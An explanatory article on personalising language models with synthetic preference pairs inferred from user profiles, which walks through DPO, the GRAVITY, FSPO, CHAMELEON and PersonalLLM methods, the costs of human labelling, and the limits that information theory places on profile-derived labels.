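# Synthetic preference pairs built from user profiles: personalising language models without human feedback

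## Preference training, personalisation and the cost of asking people

A language model computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far. Developers first train it on a huge amount of text, which makes it fluent but doesn't give it a consistent way of answering requests. They then tune it, and much of this tuning uses comparisons in which people read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Tuning on these comparisons is called preference training, and it usually produces one model for everybody.

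Personalisation means fitting a model's output to a particular user, for example to her interests, reading level or preferred tone. Preference training can do this if someone knows which of two texts the user would pick. The obvious way to find out is to ask her, but in a newer method a model infers a user profile from existing data about her, such as her product reviews. The profile is a structured description of her demographics, interests, personality traits and values, and it determines which text in each pair counts as preferred. This produces profile-grounded pairs, which the user plays no part in labelling. *GRAVITY* (Dey, Rosa and colleagues, 2025) used this method to tailor book descriptions to Amazon reviewers.

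### Learning from pairs

Preference training normally starts from a model that developers have already trained to reproduce good example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then train it on comparisons between answers, partly because relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two answers, the chosen one $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$ ($w$ and $l$ stand for winner and loser).

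To learn from such pairs, one needs an assumption about where choices come from. Most methods borrow it from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each text $y$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two texts and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference counts. Add ten points to both texts and the prediction stays where it was, so a pair carries no information about whether either text is any good in absolute terms.

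The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to earn high reward without straying too far from where it started. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this second problem has an exact solution. The best model gives each text its original probability, multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn that around and the reward becomes $\beta$ times the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both texts in a pair share the prompt, so the extra term cancels. No separate reward model is left to train. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) minimises the loss that remains, here with the user profile $u$ added as a condition:

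$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,u) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, each with the profile of the user it belongs to, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over that dataset.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\theta$ its adjustable weights; $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,u)$ is the probability it gives to text $y$, given the prompt and the profile.
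- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training, usually the SFT model.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that governs how far the model may drift from the reference.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm, so $\Delta(y)$ measures how far the model in training has moved from the reference in the log-probability it gives to text $y$.

Without $u$, this is the original loss. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) added $u$ in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, and Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used their version in *PRISM-X* to train a model for an experiment with human participants. That version mixes in a second copy of the loss for a generic user, so that the model can also respond to users it wasn't trained on. When the profile is ordinary text in the prompt, $x$ already contains it and the original loss needs no change.

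In an invented example, a prompt asks for a description of a novel set in a lighthouse. Because the user's profile lists an interest in history, the description that focuses on the period is labelled "chosen" and the one that focuses on the romance is labelled "rejected".

| Text | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, model in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (the period) | −40 | −37 | +3 |
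| Rejected (the romance) | −38 | −42 | −4 |

Before training, the two models are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.69$. After the shift in the table, the gap between the changes is $3-(-4)=7$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.7) = 0.40$. With $\beta = 0.3$, the value Dey and colleagues used, it is $-\log\sigma(2.1) = 0.12$. At the higher $\beta$, the same shift brings the loss close to zero, so there is less pressure to move further from the reference.

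Each training step raises the probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected one, and it makes larger changes for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a method without this weighting, the model responded to requests for summaries by repeating the word "when".

If the profile is wrong and this reader would have preferred the romance, the correct label would give a loss of 1.10 instead of 0.40 at the same point, with $\beta = 0.1$, and training would push the model in the opposite direction. The formula has no term for who supplied the label or how sure they were, so it treats a label guessed from a profile the same as one the reader gave.

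### Ways to personalise a model

The simplest method, prompt-based personalisation, leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts information about the user into the prompt. According to Kirk and colleagues in *PRISM-X*, deployed systems typically work this way. The information may be a line of demographics, a few of the user's own texts as examples, or a summary of the user's history written by another model. The method requires no training, and the developer can change the prompt immediately. Its success depends on what the prompt contains and on how well the model can infer a taste in prose from details such as "retired, lives in Porto". Li and colleagues add that users can seldom state their preferences in full.

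SFT on a user's texts goes further and changes the model's weights. The model learns to write like the texts she has written or liked. But the training data contains only positive examples, and a person's own writing may be a poor guide to what she enjoys reading, since someone who writes terse reviews may love long novels.

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of texts, moving it towards the preferred text and away from the other. Earlier personalised versions often trained a separate model for each dimension of taste, such as friendliness or completeness. This becomes expensive as the number of dimensions grows, and someone has to list them beforehand. Li and colleagues instead train one language model together with a small set of numbers for each user. In one of their designs, these numbers combine a component shared by all users with a personal offset, and a new user gets only the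 shared component.

These methods overlap because a model tuned with $u$ as a condition must still be given $u$ when it generates text. Comparisons between "tuning" and "prompting" therefore often compare tuning plus a profile with a profile alone.

### What pooling hides

Without $u$ in the loss, the model has to treat all labels as though one person had given them. Li and colleagues call this assumption preference uniformity, and they prove that the fitted preference for a given prompt and pair of texts then equals the share of labels on each side. If seven people in ten choose text A, the model gives A a 70% chance of being preferred, whoever is asking. That is off by 30 points for the seven, who would always choose A, and by 70 for the other three, who never would. The pooled estimate fits a smaller minority even worse. If nine in ten choose A, it is off by 10 points for the majority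 and 90 for the minority.

How much this matters depends on how much people disagree. The best-known evidence comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024), which includes a survey of 1,500 people, born in 75 countries and living in 38, about what matters in a language model. Most agreed on the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness, which had average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. The average was only 54 for whether a model should reflect their own values, and the answers spread widely on either side. Pooling preferences therefore does little harm on qualities such as factuality, but it hides people's differences over whether a model should reflect their values.

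Participants' choices varied as well. They saw replies from up to four models at a time, drawn from a set of 21. In the representative American sample, the most popular model would be a person's first choice against three random rivals about 45% of the time. Chance would give 25%, so people share some preferences, but more than half the time they would choose another model. Some of that is surely noise, since the same person might choose differently on another day. But differences between people persisted even among participants who had asked practically the same question. One such group, who asked about the existence of God, contained seven religious and seven irreligious people.

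Pooled training keeps some of this. Different people ask about different things, and as Kirk and colleagues note in *PRISM-X*, a pooled model can pick up preferences that go with certain kinds of prompt. But it can't give two people different answers to the same prompt.

### The price of a judgement

PRISM also shows what asking people costs. Participants, recruited through the crowdwork platform Prolific in November and December 2023, filled in a survey about themselves, then held up to six conversations each and rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings. At £9 an hour and 70 minutes on average, each participant cost about £10.50, which brings total pay to about £15,750, or 23 pence a rating.

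The wages are not prohibitive, but they exclude ethics review, a purpose-built interface and the researchers' own time. Newer rivals to the tested models had also been released before the paper appeared. Kirk and colleagues remark that the "expense and inconvenience" of research with humans makes simulated responses more attractive.

Personalisation is limited by the number of judgements available from each person. PRISM has about 46 ratings per participant, which convert into at most about 45 preference pairs. Dey and colleagues train on roughly 1,000 pairs per reader. At PRISM's pace, a participant would need about 26 hours to supply that many, and other people's judgements could not replace theirs. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) also wanted data sorted by user, but they judged collecting it from humans "difficult and time-consuming" and generated over a million synthetic preferences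 instead.

### From human labels to guessed ones

Language models were labelling preference pairs well before anyone used such labels for personalisation. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's, guided by a short list of written principles, but kept human labels for helpfulness. Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback and from human feedback, extended AI labels to helpfulness and summarisation. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), human evaluators showed no statistically significant preference on those two tasks between models trained on AI labels and models trained on human labels, and they rated the AI-labelled model higher on harmlessness.

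AI labelling was also cheaper, though perhaps by less than the Google researchers' estimate of \$0.06 per AI label and \$0.67 per human label suggests. The human figure is the list price of a commercial annotation service, and the estimate omits the cost of training annotators and setting up the labelling model. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports an actual cost of \$1,000, at \$18 an hour, for 2,000 rankings and 4,000 ratings, or about \$0.17 per judgement. The tasks differ, so the two human prices aren't exactly comparable, but a ratio of about three to one looks as defensible as eleven to one.

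Using a model to label preferences changes their source as well as their price. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that the preferences then trace back to "whichever artifact is doing the labelling" rather than to a sample of people. The errors also change. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* repeats a common description of human feedback as noisy but fairly unbiased, and describes AI feedback as consistent but systematically slanted. Collecting more labels, however cheap they are, averages out the noise but not the slant.

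Profile-grounded pairs go further by having the model guess what one particular person would choose. Any reader can check a harmfulness label against the written principle and dispute it, but only the reviewer herself can say whether the model has correctly picked the book description she would enjoy. The method is designed to avoid having to ask her. Dey and colleagues write that their results do not imply that synthetic data can replace human feedback.

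### Preference, choice and value

"What the user wants" can be taken to mean a stated preference, a choice, a value or an inferred value. Suppose a woman tells a friend that she would rather cook than order in, which is a stated preference. That evening she orders a pizza, which is a choice. She values an unhurried hour with her children before bed, which explains why she cooks on most days and ordered pizza on this one. The delivery company's model has data on forty of her orders but none on her children, and it infers that she values convenience. This inferred value fits her orders and may be partly true, but she has never stated it and might not recognise herself in it.

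A preference pair records a choice, or a guess at one. Building a pair from a profile takes two inferences, first from traces to a value and then from the value to what the person would pick. PRISM's participants described themselves, which makes the first inference unnecessary, but the results still give some reason to worry about the second. Kirk and colleagues found weak correlations between the qualities people said in the survey that they wanted in a model and the reasons they later gave for preferring one reply to another. The researchers offer several explanations, including that people misjudge their own priorities in the abstract, and that someone who cares about safety may never have raised a topic where safety was at stake.

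## How preference pairs are generated from a profile

GRAVITY turns a person's book reviews into labelled preference pairs. It uses models to infer the person's values from the reviews, and then to infer their choices from those values. Dey and colleagues first circulated the method in October 2025 and published it in March 2026 in the proceedings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

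### From reviews to a profile

The reviews come from a public collection of about 571 million Amazon product reviews, written between 1996 and 2023. Dey and colleagues selected 100 people each from the United States, Brazil, India and Japan, all of whom had rated at least 50 books. On average, the Americans had written 79 reviews and the Japanese 53.

Part of the profile comes from counting which genres a person reviews most and listing them as her interests. Age and gender are harder to determine, so text classifiers guess them from her reviews. These classifiers were trained on blog posts, and people may write differently when they review a novel. Another model, trained to detect personality in text, rates her on the Big Five traits used in most personality research (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

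Values take more machinery. Dey and colleagues drew up 150 short "seed statements" on culture, society, ethics, politics, morals and religion, based on three well-known frameworks:

- Hofstede's cultural dimensions compare countries, for example by how readily people accept authority. One statement derived from them is that nobody should question a leader's decisions.
- Schwartz's theory of basic values lists motives such as security, tradition and self-direction. One of its statements is that life should be full of adventure and new experiences.
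- The World Values Survey has put similar questions to people in many countries since the 1980s. One of its statements is that men, on the whole, make better political leaders than women.

For each statement, OpenAI's GPT-4o receives the person's reviews and demographics and picks "support", "no support" or "neutral", according to how well the statement reflects their beliefs. This produces 60,000 judgments for the 400 reviewers. For a typical reviewer, the model judges more than twice as many statements as it receives reviews.

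By contrast, researchers using Schwartz's questionnaires or the World Values Survey find out what people think by asking them. Hofstede's dimensions describe national averages, which are a poor guide to any individual Brazilian.

### From the profile to pairs

Interest pairs contrast what the reviewer reads with what she probably doesn't. The 400 reviewers' books fall into 382 categories. A small model turns each category's name into a vector, a list of numbers, so that names with similar meanings have vectors close together. The three categories furthest from her favourite are used as the ones she probably doesn't read. Some pairs contrast the names of two categories, and others contrast the published descriptions of highly rated books from each. This produces 90 to 240 pairs per reviewer.

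The distant category's name must have little in common with that of her favourite, but the method doesn't require evidence that she dislikes the category. The contrasts are also very coarse. Someone who reads historical fiction presumably prefers it to engineering, but a model can't learn from that whether to build a description around the period or the romance.

For values, GPT-4o writes three pairs of short scenes for every seed statement. One scene in each pair illustrates the statement and the other contradicts it. For the statement that leisure is important in life, for example, one scene shows Maria switching off her laptop and joining her friends for a walk in the park, while the other shows John working late every evening and insisting that leisure is a waste of time. Every reviewer gets the same 450 pairs with different labels. A verdict of "support" makes Maria's scene the chosen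 text and John's the rejected one, and "no support" swaps them. Dey and colleagues give 450 as the maximum per person, so a "neutral" verdict presumably produces no pairs.

GRAVITY takes its personality pairs from two existing datasets, TRAIT and Big5-Chat, using 300 items, sixty for each trait. Each item describes a situation and gives one answer typical of people who score high on a trait and another typical of people who score low, but none for people in the middle. The reviewer's estimated personality determines which answer counts as chosen.

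A reviewer with no neutral verdicts therefore has between 840 and 990 pairs, about half of which depend on GPT-4o's interpretation of her values.

### One reader, from review to description

Helena is an invented Brazilian reviewer. In a review of a historical novel, she writes that she cheered when the daughter turned down the husband her father had picked and opened a bakery, and that the siege chapters dragged. She reviews more historical fiction than anything else. The classifiers correctly label her a middle-aged woman, and the personality model rates her high on openness. GPT-4o gets this review along with sixty others, has to decide whether she agrees that people should be free to think, choose and act for themselves, and picks "support".

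Three of her pairs might look like this. The country fair comes from TRAIT, in paraphrase, and the other two are made up.

| Basis in the profile | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Interest: historical fiction | The description of a well-rated historical novel | The description of a well-rated engineering handbook |
| Value: freedom to choose for oneself | Ana turns down a place in the family firm to train as a nurse. She tells her parents that the decision is hers. | Paulo takes the job his uncles chose for him. He says young people shouldn't decide such things alone. |
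| Personality: high openness | At a country fair, visit every artist's booth and ask about the work. | At a country fair, start with the food stalls that everyone recommends. |

After training, the model gets Helena's profile and the novel set in a lighthouse. Suppose the publisher's description is: "In 1911 Clara comes home to keep the lamp while her father is ill. Then a surveyor rows ashore." For Helena the model might write: "Everyone in the village expects Clara to marry and leave the lamp to the men. In the winter of 1911 she climbs the tower anyway."

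Helena may well like that better, but the villagers' expectations aren't in the original description and may not be in the book. The chain of inference also depends on one interpretation of one remark. Perhaps Helena's grandmother kept a bakery, and what Helena enjoyed was the bread. The inference about freedom would then be wrong, or right by luck, but the pair about Ana and Paulo would look the same.

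### What "no support" covers

"No support" can mean that Helena's reviews show she rejects a statement, or that they contain no evidence for it. In both cases, the scene that contradicts the statement becomes her preferred text when the verdict becomes a pair. Suppose she never mentions leisure and GPT-4o picks "no support". Training then moves the model towards John, who thinks free time is a waste, even though the sixty novels she has read in her free time suggest that she disagrees.

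Even when she does disagree with a statement, she may not agree with the scene that contradicts it. One statement says that the person trusts people of other nationalities. In the contradicting scene, Mark keeps a foreign teammate away from the important parts of a project and mutters that people from other countries aren't reliable. Someone who thinks that trust depends on the individual might well decline to endorse the statement, and the scene with Mark would then become her preferred text.

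Many of the statements concern things that book reviews rarely touch. GPT-4o has to judge whether a reviewer believes that religion is always right when it conflicts with science, and whether they think men make better political leaders. If it has only fifty reviews of thrillers and the words "senior", "male" and "India", it will base its judgement mostly on those three words. It can answer "neutral", but the prompt doesn't reserve that answer for missing evidence. Any value it assigns without support in the person's words or behaviour is invented, and because each statement has three pairs of scenes, each invented value becomes three training examples.

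Dey and colleagues acknowledge that inferring profiles introduces uncertainty and noise. They checked some of GPT-4o's value judgements with participants in their user study, but there the model worked from ten answers each participant had given about their own values, a much better starting point than reviews.

Such data can also contain more ordinary errors. In the examples that Dey and colleagues print, the statement that a wife who earns more than her husband is almost certain to cause problems has the same scenes, word for word, as the statement about trusting foreigners. This is probably a slip in preparing the table. If it is also in the training data, a verdict about household income trains the model on attitudes to other nationalities. Someone could proofread the 450 pairs of scenes in a day or two, but proofreading 60,000 verdicts is impractical.

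### One model for four hundred readers

Dey and colleagues use DPO to tune a single model on all the pairs. The October 2025 version of their paper gives two starting points for it. The training settings list Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with about three billion weights, but a comparison with SFT uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and describes that as the original approach. The difference matters somewhat because a larger model would probably follow a profile in the prompt better even without tuning. In either case, the method takes little compute. Training adjusts a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA) and took about 11 hours on two graphics processors.

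Every training prompt begins with the reviewer's age, gender, country and personality traits, followed by a paragraph of at most six sentences about her values, which a model writes from her verdicts. The question and the two texts come next. All reviewers get the same scenes, so two reviewers with opposite verdicts on leisure contribute the same pair with opposite labels. A model that ignored the profile couldn't get both labels right, so training pushes it to use the profile, which lets one set of weights serve 400 people.

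Drawing the paragraph and the labels from the same verdicts also makes some pairs easy. If Helena's paragraph mentions that she values free time, the prompt already contains the answer to the pair about Maria and John. If that verdict was wrong, the paragraph and the label share the mistake, so they agree whatever Helena thinks. But six sentences can't cover all 150 verdicts, so for those left out, the model has to work from the rest of the profile, including her age, gender and country.

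The prompt for a personalised description contains the same profile and a request to make a given book's description more engaging. The model was not trained directly on this task. The only training pairs that contain book descriptions compare two different books, and the rest are scenes and answers to questions about country fairs. GRAVITY therefore relies on transfer, in that a model that has learned that Helena sides with Ana should also present Clara as a woman who makes up her own mind. This is plausible, but the pairs don't guarantee it.

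Dey and colleagues compare GRAVITY with PrefAlign, a simpler recipe that trains the model on the final task itself. GPT-4o receives a reader's age, gender and country and writes two descriptions of a book, one more engaging than the other. Each reader gets at least 100 such pairs. Both texts now describe the same book, but the rejected one is deliberately dull, and hardly anyone would choose it. The pairs therefore mostly teach the model to write lively descriptions and teach it little about Helena. Two equally lively descriptions, one focused on the period and the other on the romance, would make the most informative comparison, but neither recipe produces such a pair.

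### Inventing the reader as well

Singh and colleagues invented all the people in their training data, so they can't misjudge them. Their method, few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO), needs no written profile of a real user. Instead, the user chooses between the answers in a few pairs, eight in the main version, and those choices go into the prompt as examples. The choices are the user's own, but eight choices between two options allow $2^8 = 256$ different patterns, so they can't describe a person completely.

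To learn to generalise from so few choices, a model has to practise on many users with many choices each, so Singh and colleagues built three synthetic datasets. One has reviews in different styles, another has explanations for different levels of education, and the third, Roleplay, has everyday advice. Roleplay is the closest to GRAVITY because its labels come from personas, which are profiles of fictional people. It has 1,500 personas, 30 for each combination of age, gender and location, and each persona has about 280 preference pairs.

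GPT-4o writes the questions. Some are questions anyone might ask, such as a request for a good podcast, while others are typical of a group, such as an older person's question about retirement. The answers to a question have to differ enough for a preference between them to mean something, but language models tend to give similar answers. When Singh and colleagues had Llama 3.2 3B answer the same question ten times, at a setting that makes its output more random, the answers still had an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 would mean the same content.

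Singh and colleagues therefore had a model list several viewpoints on each question and write a separate answer from each one. On how to learn to cook, the viewpoints might be watching videos, using a recipe book or taking a class. This lowered the average similarity between answers to 0.78, and drawing the answers from several models lowered it to 0.71. The viewpoints come with assumptions about who holds them. In the cooking example, they suggest that videos suit younger people who are at ease with technology, and that books and classes may suit older people or those with more time and money. If the model that labels the pairs makes the same assumptions, it will match each persona to the viewpoint expected of its age group.

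To label a pair, GPT-4o receives the persona, the question and both answers, and picks the better answer for that persona. Singh and colleagues found that scoring each answer separately against a rubric gave noisy results. Comparisons are known to be sensitive to the order of the answers, so the researchers submit every pair twice, once in each order, and drop the pair if the choice changes. They also instruct the model to disregard the fact that many answers are short.

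The filter removes one source of error, but it probably also removes pairs where the persona has no strong preference. The remaining pairs therefore represent personas with clearer tastes than people usually have.

One of the printed examples shows how much a surviving label can still depend on judgement. The persona is a 46-year-old journalist in Asia who wants a film for family night. The chosen answer recommends an independent comedy from New Zealand, and the rejected answer recommends a documentary about how trees communicate. Her persona mentions variety and innovative experiences, which fits the comedy. But it also mentions learning new skills and an interest in sustainable practices, so one could easily argue for the documentary.

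Singh and colleagues also control how much the personas disagree. They measure how often two users' labels differ and regenerate the data if the rate is too high, because a model can apply what it learned from one user to another only if the two have something in common. The amount of disagreement in the data is therefore partly a design decision and can't count as a finding about people. They also chose recommendation topics like travel and left out politics and values, where amplifying a bias would do more harm. GRAVITY's seed statements, by contrast, directly address religion and the role of women.

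### Letting chance complete the persona

A short persona leaves most preferences open. If it doesn't include any food preferences, GPT-4o may mark vegan cake recipes as preferred in one pair and a steakhouse for date night in the next. One person is unlikely to hold both preferences, and a model can't learn much about a user from contradictory pairs.

Singh and colleagues solve this by adding to the persona as they label pairs. If the persona doesn't determine the answer for a pair, GPT-4o picks one at random and adds a sentence to the persona so that any later labeller would make the same choice. For example, if it picks a vegan cake, it adds a preference for plant-based food, which also rules out a steakhouse in another pair. After this has been done for a number of pairs, all of that user's pairs are labelled again using the finished persona.

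To measure the effect, they had GPT-4o label the same cases repeatedly, ten times for each prompt, and calculated the entropy of the labels. If a share $p$ of the labels goes to one answer, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The entropy of the labels is zero when they all agree and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, when they split evenly. Nats are the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. Refining the personas lowered the average from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. If all cases were alike, the split would have changed from about 66/34 to about 97/3.

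Both figures are averages, so 0.13 could also mean that a fifth of the cases were still undecided and the rest completely settled. With only ten labels per case, 0.64 is about the average entropy that random choices would produce, because ten tosses of a fair coin seldom split exactly five to five. If Singh and colleagues calculated their entropy directly from the ten labels, the original personas may have given GPT-4o no basis for choosing.

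The drop to 0.13 shows that the finished personas determine the labels. This was almost inevitable, because GPT-4o wrote its own earlier choices into them. The drop does not measure whether the personas resemble real people. One printed persona is a 56-year-old Swiss financial analyst who likes local cuisine and films with social commentary, worries about the health effects of cooking methods, and "appreciates character customization". The last two details seem to be left over from particular questions, presumably about kitchens and video games.

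Singh and colleagues don't need any single persona to be realistic, so this isn't a serious problem for them. The idea comes from robotics, where engineers train a robot in thousands of simulated rooms with randomly varied properties. Most of these rooms are unlike any real one, but the range is wide enough to include the real room. Similarly, if the personas vary enough, a real user should fall within their range. The random choices help create this variety. They also address the objection that a model can only produce stereotypes, since a persona can in principle end up with any combination of preferences.

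Random choice only partly prevents stereotyping, because GPT-4o uses it only when it judges the persona insufficient to decide the preference. If it infers from "Swiss financial analyst" that the person is a cautious investor, it labels the pair accordingly and makes no random choice. A language model's random picks may also favour one side. And real people's preferences tend to be linked, for reasons such as income, upbringing or an injury. Separate random choices won't reproduce those links, except where the model itself introduces them.

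Random completion would be much harder to defend in GRAVITY, because Helena, unlike an invented analyst, is a real person who could object that she has no opinion on cooking methods. Assigning her a preference at random and labelling her pairs with it would deliberately put invented values into the data.

In an extended version of FSPO, Singh and colleagues also train the model to infer a description of the user from her few choices, then use it to answer her question. The model learns to write these descriptions from preference pairs in which both texts describe the user and the chosen one is closer in meaning to her true persona. Building these pairs requires knowing the true persona, so it only works for invented users.

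One published example starts from the profile of a 53-year-old North American woman who writes a popular travel blog and likes dark humour. From her choices, the model describes someone who values nature, community and personal growth over technology and possessions. Singh and colleagues consider this a good match. The profile and the description share a concern for wellbeing and responsible choices, but the description omits the blog and the dark humour, and it would suit many people.

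### Pairs from a user's own history

*Personalize Your LLM* (Zhang, Adila and colleagues, 2025) starts from a user's history, as GRAVITY does, but uses no psychological framework. Its method, CHAMELEON, selects the few items that stand out most along the main directions in which the history varies, with at most ten in the main experiments. A language model then writes one short description of the user's characteristics and preferences, and another of the style of an answer that takes no account of the user. The model responds to the same request twice, guided by a different description each time, and the two responses form a pair. In the paper's example, the request is to tag a film, and the personal response is "action" while the neutral one is "crime".

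The rejected response here is the one the model writes without a user description. This is more sensible than using a deliberately dull text or a book from a distant genre, because the difference between the two responses is exactly what the model attributes to the user. However, the personalised response is labelled as better only because the model had the user's description when writing it, and nobody checks whether she would have said "action". Zhang and colleagues discard pairs in which the two responses are identical.

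They don't use the pairs for DPO. The pairs serve to find two directions in the model's internal activations (the long lists of numbers that its layers pass on), $\theta^P$ for personal responses and $\theta^N$ for neutral ones. While the model generates text, the method edits the output $x$ of selected layers in two steps:

$$x' = x + \frac{\langle x,\theta^P\rangle}{\langle\theta^P,\theta^P\rangle}\,\theta^P, \qquad x'' = x' - \frac{\langle x',\theta^N\rangle}{\langle\theta^N,\theta^N\rangle}\,\theta^N$$

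The angle brackets stand for the dot product, so each fraction measures how much of the activation lies along that direction. The first step doubles the personal part, and the second removes the neutral part. The weights never change, so the method takes very little compute.

It is less clear how much of the direction is specific to the user. Zhang and colleagues got better results when they pooled many users' pairs and calculated one direction for the whole group, and the results improved as the group grew to 100. On film tags, which they compared with the tags users had given, the unedited Mistral model was right 19.8% of the time. With editing, it was right 39.6% of the time for users with a history and 36.3% for new users without one, whose directions came entirely from other people's pairs. The two groups of test users differ, so the comparison is rough, but most of the improvement seems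 to come from something users have in common, perhaps just the way people tag films.

The gains also depended on the amount of history. They were small with very few items and shrank again with too many. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a long history brings in unrelated or outdated material. GRAVITY, which gives GPT-4o a person's complete reviews, may have the same problem with tastes that have changed since 1996.

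### Users made of reward models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, do without a description of the user altogether. They start from ten reward models that other developers had already trained. These models mostly agree on which of a good and a bad answer is better, but Zollo and colleagues expected them to disagree about which of several good answers is best. A simulated user is a weighted mixture of the ten:

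$$R^i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w^i_b \, \mathrm{RM}_b(x,y)$$

Here $\mathrm{RM}_b(x,y)$ is the score that reward model $b$ gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, and $w^i_b$ is the weight that user $i$ places on that model. Suppose there are two models instead of ten, and answer A scores 2 and 0 on them while answer B scores 1 and 1.5. For a user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, A totals 1.8 and B totals 1.05, so she prefers A. For a user with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, A totals 0.6 and B totals 1.35, so she prefers B. The same calculation can label every pair of answers for any number of synthetic users with very little computation.

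The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random shares that add up to one. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly each user's weight is spread across the ten reward models. When $\alpha$ is very small, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one model, so there are in effect only ten kinds of user. When it is large, all users have similar mixtures and therefore similar preferences. Much of the analysis uses 1,000 users with $\alpha = 0.05$. The answers come from eight language models, each of which responded to 10,402 open-ended prompts. These were strong models for their time, chosen so that few answers would be bad enough for every user to reject.

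Zollo and colleagues designed this as an alternative to persona prompting, in which a model judges answers as a person of a given age, profession or ethnicity would. They compared their mixtures with 500 such personas. A majority of the personas favoured the same answer on close to 90% of the prompts, while a majority of the mixtures did so on only about half. At least five of the eight answers were some persona's favourite on about 30% of the prompts, and some mixture's favourite on about 60%.

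This is a warning for any method that derives labels from a written profile, because a model may give much the same label regardless of the profile. But the comparison is slightly unfair to personas, because the judge in the persona condition was a single reward model with a persona added to its prompt. That model was trained to score answers, not to play characters, and a chat model such as GPT-4o might respond more strongly to the personas.

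A wider spread of preferences isn't necessarily more realistic, and Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their simulated users closely resemble people. They offer them as a test bed for methods that learn from a user's choices. The mixtures are of little use to a method like GRAVITY, because these users can be known only through their choices and have no age, country or beliefs to put in a prompt.

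## What a synthetic label can tell a model about a real person

GRAVITY infers a profile of each reader and works out every label from it, so even a thousand labelled pairs per reader can't contain any information about her that the profile lacks. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory.

### From a person to her pairs

Take Helena, the invented Brazilian reviewer. Let $V$ be her actual values, $T$ her traces (her reviews and her country), $P$ the full profile inferred from them, with all 150 verdicts, and $D$ the resulting pairs:

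$$V \rightarrow T \rightarrow P \rightarrow D$$

In such a chain, each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. The pairs depend on Helena's profile, ready-made texts and random sampling, and only the profile contains information about her.

The mutual information $I(V;P)$ measures how much knowing the profile reduces uncertainty about her values. Its unit here is the bit, which is enough to settle an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For the chain above, the theorem gives

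$$I(V;D) \le I(V;P) \le I(V;T)$$

The proof is short. The information that the profile and the pairs together contain about $V$ can be split in two ways:

$$I(V;P,D) = I(V;P) + I(V;D\mid P) = I(V;D) + I(V;P\mid D)$$

The term $I(V;D\mid P)$ is the information about $V$ that the pairs would add for someone who already had the profile. It is zero because the pairs come from the profile. That leaves $I(V;D) = I(V;P) - I(V;P\mid D)$. Mutual information is never negative, so the pairs contain at most as much information about $V$ as the profile does.

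Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, use the same proof for synthetic training data in general. They focus mainly on models that train repeatedly on their own output. Such a model can gain information about its task only from a source outside the loop, such as a proof checker or fresh human data. They don't discuss user profiles, so applying the chain to GRAVITY extends their argument.

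In GRAVITY's user study, participants agreed with GPT-4o's inferences 84% of the time. Suppose a verdict on whether a reader thinks people should be free to choose for themselves is right at that rate, and that readers split evenly on the question. The verdict then contains about 0.37 bits of information about the reader's view. GRAVITY turns it into three pairs, which together still contain 0.37 bits because they all repeat the same verdict. The three pairs together are therefore still right 84% of the time, while a majority vote of three judges with that accuracy would be right 93% of the time if they made their mistakes independently.

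### What the labelling model knows about other people

The pairs can still be useful. GPT-4o has learned from a huge amount of text how people's tastes and opinions are related, so it can treat a remark about a bakery as evidence of the reviewer's values. Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could conclude from Helena's reviews if that reader already knew how reviews and values are related in the population. A small Llama model falls far short of that ideal, but training on GPT-4o's labels may bring it closer.

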